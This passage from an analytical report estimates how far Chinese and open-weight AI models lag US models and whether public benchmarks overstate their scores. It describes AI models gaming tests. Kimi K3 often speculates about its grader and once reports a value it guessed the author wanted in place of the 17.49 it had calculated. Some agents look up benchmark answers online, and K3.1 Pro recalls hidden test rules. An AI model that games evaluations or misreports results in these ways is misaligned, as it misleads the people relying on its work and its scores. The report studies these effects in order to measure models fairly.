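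Cursor found smaller drops on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers more programming languages. The table shows each model at its highest listed setting.

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
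| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 15 points to 6 in the strict harness. Lookups may also help explain why Opus 4.8 clearly beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified but not on PortBench in CAISI's tests. However, it is unclear whether Opus 4.8 had internet access in those tests.

Let h_U be the number of points that lookups add to the US model's public score and h_C the number they add to the Chinese model's. If the private test offers nothing to look up, then

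D without lookups = D + h_U − h_C.

Suppose a US model scores 26 points lower on a private test than on a public one, and 14 of those points are lost because it can no longer look up answers. A Chinese model that never looked up answers loses 20 points. D, the Chinese model's loss minus the US model's, is then −6, which suggests that the US model is more overfitted. Without the effect of lookups, the US model loses only 12 points and D is 8, which suggests the opposite.

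Jain's study includes no model from a Chinese developer, so h_C is unknown. Chinese agents with the same access may look up answers just as often. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain adds that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor's prompt told it to keep working without stopping. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes its own benchmark built from unpublished code. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible.

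When the US company Meta launched its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that rank with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

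The leaderboard had no fixed set of questions to leak, so Maverick was a case of tuning for the benchmark, made worse because the ranked model was different from the released one. Comparing Maverick's rank at launch with the released model's results on a fresh test would have shown a large drop for a US model.

### How often Kimi K3 mentions being tested

In July 2026, after noticing that Kimi K3 constantly referred to a "grader", LatchBio counted how often several models mentioned a grader or a reference solution, or discussed how the test was made. K3 did so in about 61% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%, the GPT-5.6 models in 10% to 14%, and Grok 4.5 in none.

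The wording of the tasks does not explain K3's high rate. In a separate safety benchmark, LatchBio compared two kinds of task. One required the model to save its answer in a file with "eval" in its name, and the other did not mention evaluation. K3 made such remarks in 26% of attempts at the first kind and 29% at the second, nearly eight times as often as any other model.

The habit sometimes affected K3's scientific work. On one task, it calculated 17.49 for the top result but reported 17.45, the value for the answer it thought the author wanted. On another, it tried several methods to see which would reproduce a list of 20 genes supplied with the task. A model might learn to work backward from a guessed answer if its training rewarded it for matching stored answers.

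Still, such remarks are weak evidence that K3's public scores are too high. LatchBio counted them with a keyword search, which misses unusual wording, so it treats the rates as lower bounds. But the search can also match unrelated phrases, such as "how the test is", which might refer to a statistical test. Grok's rate of zero suggests that false matches were rare.

Differences in what the models write down are a bigger problem. LatchBio suspects that other models also recognize tests but say so less openly. OpenAI and Anthropic often supply only a summary of a model's reasoning, whereas anyone running an open-weight model can read all of it. LatchBio's ranking held after adjusting for the length of the records, but the adjustment cannot account for remarks that a summary left out.

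Across LatchBio's benchmarks, attempts that contained these remarks tended to score lower and used about four times as many output tokens. Hard tasks might explain both the remarks and the lower scores, since a model may be more likely to guess at what the author wanted when it is stuck. Either way, guessing at the grader did not visibly improve K3's scores on these tests.

K3's actual scores are more informative. K3 scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of LatchBio's biology benchmarks, although its public coding scores were similar to those of much newer US models. Overfitting would produce a gap in this direction, but so would training that focused on programming more than biology.

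### A checklist for new claims

A reader can test a new claim that Chinese models overfit with the following questions.

1. Do the two tests require the same kind of work at the same difficulty? If not, look for results from people, or from models that came out before either test.
2. Who hosted the Chinese model? The evaluator should have reproduced one of the developer's published scores on the same servers, preferably on a test that uses tools.
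3. Did all the models have the same harness and enough tokens? Check whether the gap changes with another harness or a higher limit.
4. Is there a US model with about the same public score, and another with open weights?
5. Could the US model have looked up answers, or could its developer have seen the private questions?
6. Was the fresh test really new to every model in the comparison?
7. Is D well above its standard error, and does it keep its sign in log-odds?
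8. Does the claim rest on scores, or only on how a model talks about being tested?

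## Converting score gaps into months of lag

A gap of 8 points can mean a lag of two months or ten, depending on how fast US models have been improving on the test. Analysts also match models and count months in different ways, and these choices can change the estimated lag as much as overfitting might.

### Timing each score level

The threshold method measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score, such as the 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. This requires no assumption about the speed of progress. If the same two models are the first to reach several score levels on one benchmark, the method counts that pair only once for that benchmark.

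In spring 2026, the researchers who run WeirdML applied this method to 17 benchmarks and collected about 110 gaps. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private or semi-private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

When the researchers counted only Chinese open-weight models, the results barely changed from July 2024 onwards, but the lag before then was notably longer. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the best Chinese open-weight models overtook the best US ones on two public rankings in late 2024. Since then, the lag of open-weight models has been a good estimate of the Chinese lag.

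Each gap measures how long Chinese models took to match a score level that US models had reached, which can be longer than the time by which the matching model trails the frontier. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, the best official Chinese score was still Kimi K2.5's 12% when CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If that score had counted, V4 Pro would have closed the gaps at every level between 12% and 46%. Grok 4 had reached 15% more than nine months before V4 Pro's release, while US models had first passed 30% only five months before it, so the same V4 Pro score would have produced gaps of both lengths.

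The average gap also depends on how often a record-setting Chinese model appears in the data. Suppose that the US frontier improves steadily, that each such model is L months behind when it comes out, and that the next one follows T months later. The lag grows from L to L + T in the meantime, so

average lag = L + T/2.

If L is 4 months and a new model sets a record every two months, the average lag is 5 months. An evaluator who tests only every third record-setting model would see a new record every six months and measure an average lag of 7 months, although the models are the same.

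### Looking backward and forward

These lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago US models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. A forward-looking lag is the time Chinese models will take to reach the current US level, which nobody can measure until they get there.

The two also differ in which gaps an analyst can count. In *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, for example, the gap to o1-preview on WeirdML was still open after 11 months, so its final length was unknown. If an analyst grouped gaps by the US model's release date, recent months would include only the gaps that closed quickly, and the lag would seem to be shrinking. The WeirdML researchers avoid this by dating each gap to the release of the open-weight model that closed it.

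### Whether public tests hide almost half the lag

At the midpoint of each range, the lag is 5 months on public tests and 9 months on private ones, so public tests understate the lag by 4 months, or 44%. The WeirdML researchers conclude that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. They suspect that open-weight developers failed to remove some test questions from their training data, trained their models to do well on the tests, or both.

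The public and private benchmarks test different skills. The public ones cover school and contest mathematics, academic knowledge, and programming and computer tasks. The private ones include research-level mathematics, grid puzzles, everyday questions with misleading details, unusual machine-learning problems and long agent tasks. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by skill and found the longest lag in reasoning. But all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so it is unclear whether the longer lag came from the skill tested or from the benchmarks being private.

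The public and private scores also come from different sources. Four of the nine public benchmarks rely largely on results submitted by developers or other contributors, and about 70% of the GSM8K scores come from developers' own reports. Outside evaluators ran the private tests. Self-reporting shortens the measured lag only if it raises open-weight scores more than closed ones. That could have happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of academic knowledge, where the self-reported scores are mainly for open-weight models.

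Six benchmarks avoid this problem because one evaluator ran every model the same way. Three are public (GPQA Diamond and two sets of contest mathematics) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Using only these six would remove the self-reported scores but further increase the difference in skills.

First-crossing dates favor the side with more tested models, because the first model to reach a level has often had a slightly lucky run, and more entries mean more chances of one. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open-weight ones. Private tests had especially sparse coverage of Chinese models at the time. The newest Chinese model with a METR result was from November 2025, and the newest with an ARC-AGI-2 result was from January 2026. Long intervals between tested models lengthen the measured lag, as the formula above shows.

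The researchers tried to correct for missing models by rejecting a gap if an untested model would probably have changed it substantially. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments. The researchers sometimes overruled it, always to accept a gap it had rejected. They published the justifications with their code, so others can check whether different decisions would change the result. These decisions matter most where few Chinese models have been tested, as on the private benchmarks.

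US companies' access to FrontierMath and ARC puzzles and poor hosting of Chinese models may each have lengthened the private lag further. Most of these problems make the difference between public and private tests look larger. But if US models gained more than Chinese models from looking up answers or tuning on public tests, they reached each level too early, which makes the public lag too long and the difference look smaller. On balance, four months is more plausible as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting than as a best estimate.

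Chinese models also did better in later results on private tests. On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lagged by five to six months.

### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one CAISI uses but works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. In simplified form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

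σ(α_b(θ_m − δ_b)),

where θ and δ are again ability and difficulty. The added slope α is larger for benchmarks on which a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

Epoch AI reports that Chinese models lagged the US frontier on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model's score and counted the time since the US frontier was last at or below that score, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

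Small revisions to the scores can change these lags. In the data behind the seven-month average, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, too far apart to count as equal. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, their scores were 146.5 and 147.3, which would count as equal under the same rule. V3.2's lag would then be measured from o3-pro or a later model, which would shorten it by about two months or more.

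The May 2026 analysis found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Under a stricter rule, which requires a higher central estimate, the average lag is six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Their margins of error overlap widely, so K2.6 could count as having caught up under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

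The average gap in that period was 8 points, which gives even longer lags. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take 6.9 months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart. The same data can therefore support a lag of four months to more than eight.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. This is consistent with the seven-month average for Chinese models over nearly the same period, because the best open-weight models were often American until late 2024.

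#### Counting the private tests twice

Adding the four-month difference between public and private tests to a lag based on the ECI would be a mistake, because the index already uses both kinds of test. Epoch AI's current list of 59 benchmarks for the index includes all eight private benchmarks from the threshold analysis, along with public ones such as GPQA Diamond and GSM8K.

Suppose the lag is 5 months on public tests and 9 on private ones, and private tests account for a share w of an index. The lag on the index is then roughly

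9w + 5(1 − w).

If w is one half, this comes to 7 months. Adding the full four months would give 11, which is longer than the lag on the private tests alone. The correction can be at most 4(1 − w) months, or 2 months here, and it should be smaller if overfitting causes only part of the four-month difference.

The share of private tests in an ECI score is hard to determine because the ECI has no fixed weights and a model's score depends on which tests it was run on. A new Chinese model with mostly public results needs a larger correction than one that was also run on the private tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to score lower on private benchmarks.

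The ECI needs less correction for bad hosting because Epoch AI uses a model's best score on each benchmark when it has results from several hosts.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up with US models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but not on the ECI. It lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, according to scaling01, who used the release dates of the US models that scored just below and just above K3. Comparing trend lines for the two countries instead gives lags of 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

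Before K3 had any ECI results, scaling01 predicted its ECI score from its Intelligence Index score, using the usual relationship between the two indexes. The prediction was 158.3, but the preliminary result was 155.5. At 14 points a year, that 2.8-point gap equals about 2.4 months. K3 therefore did better on the Intelligence Index than models with the same ECI score usually do. This could be because it overfitted the tests in that index or because Moonshot concentrated on agents and programming. It could also be chance, since the result was within the prediction's margin of error.

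*On Kimi K3* points out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. By that measure, K3 continued the earlier rate of progress and did not suddenly close the gap.

scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, had an estimated ECI of 161. The Chinese trend line would reach that score in March 2027, which makes the lag 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14. More than three of those months had already passed when K3 came out. On Moonshot's own, steeper trend line, the lag would be 8.6 months.

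### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most recent overall estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, designed for comparing models released years apart. He measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights were released.

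Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by this count. Its weights came out on 4 November, and it scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. K3.1 Pro had been available through Moonshot's service since 23 October, and counting to that date instead gives a lag of 52 days.

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when it was released, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December. This lag is therefore not specific to Chinese developers.

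K3.1 Pro looked even stronger on the Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

Some of that score may come from recalled test rules. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists ten benchmarks behind the score, including Terminal-Bench 4.0. On that benchmark, K3.1 Pro sometimes stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. At worst, recall accounted for about 14 points of its Terminal-Bench score. If all ten benchmarks had equal weight, removing those points would lower the index score by 1.4, to 53.6. K3.1 Pro would still be slightly ahead of the three US models at 53, so leakage on this one benchmark can't explain its high rank.

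K3.1 Pro was further behind on new and private tests. It trailed by four to six months on MathArena's recent research questions and by four to five months on UK AISI's new simulated networks. These lags are about two to four months longer than the one Raschka measured when the weights were released, but the tests cover only mathematics and cybersecurity. An ECI score would allow a broader comparison, but a search in early December found none for K3.1 Pro.

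K3.1 Pro's score also suggests that the forward-looking estimate of 11 months was too long. It scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5's ECI of 160 is close to Mythos Preview's estimated ECI. If the two Anthropic models are also close on the Progress Index, then K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, reached that level about seven months after Mythos Preview launched.

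Forecasts can also be too optimistic about open-weight models. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted a frontier open-weight model for that date, but Raschka found the best one 93 days behind on that day.

### Estimates by type of test

Estimates of the same model's lag can differ widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap in that analysis. CAISI put the same model eight months behind. For GLM-5.2, the Intelligence Index gives a lag of 3.4 months, while UK AISI's cyber tests give four to seven months.

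Lags also differ by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate of six to seven months on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

In the table, "mixed" means an index or suite combines public and private tests. Dates in brackets are release dates for single models and the period covered for groups of models.

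| Test | Type | Model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks, threshold method | Public | Best open-weight models (spring 2026) | 4–6 |
| Intelligence Index | Mixed | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 |
| Intelligence Index | Mixed | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 |
| Intelligence Index | Mixed | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2–1.6 |
| Progress Index | Overall index | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 3.1 |
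| Progress Index | Overall index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 2.1 when the weights came out, 3.1 on 3 December |
| ECI | Mixed | Best Chinese models (2023–2025) | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| ECI | Mixed | Best open-weight models (January–May 2026) | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| ECI, preliminary | Mixed | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4–5.3 |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | Mixed | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 |
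| Eight benchmarks, threshold method | Private or semi-private | Best open-weight models (spring 2026) | 8–10 |
| FrontierMath | Mostly private | Best Chinese open-weight models (January 2026) | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | about 5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | almost 6 |
| UK government cyber tests | Government-run | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 |
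| New UK government cyber exercises | Government-run | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 4–5 |
| Recent mathematics research questions | Fresh | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 4–6 |

Lags estimated from public tests alone most need a correction for overfitting. The threshold analysis supports a correction of at most four months, and the true figure is probably lower. The correction should also vary by developer, because the leak search found far more test material in Baidu's base model than in DeepSeek's.

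Adding up to about two months to an ECI lag is reasonable if private tests have roughly half the influence on the index. Lags from private tests need no further correction for overfitting to public questions. Some may need to be shortened if US companies could see the questions or the evaluator skipped some Chinese releases.

The Intelligence Index lags need more careful interpretation because the index gives so much weight to agents and programming. The short lag may be accurate for someone choosing a programming model, but for mathematics or cybersecurity, the lag measured in that subject is a better guide than the index lag plus a fixed number of months.

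A lag measured on release day must be adjusted before it can be compared with an average over time, because the lag grows until the next record-setting Chinese model arrives. If that model arrives four months after K3.1 Pro's weights, the average lag on the Progress Index over that period will be 2.1 + 4/2, or about 4.1 months. That is close to Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026, although the release-day lag is only about half that average.

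Unreleased models require a separate adjustment. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Adding such delays makes sense when estimating what each country's companies have built, but not when comparing models that the public can use. A fair estimate would also have to include the time Chinese companies hold their models before release.
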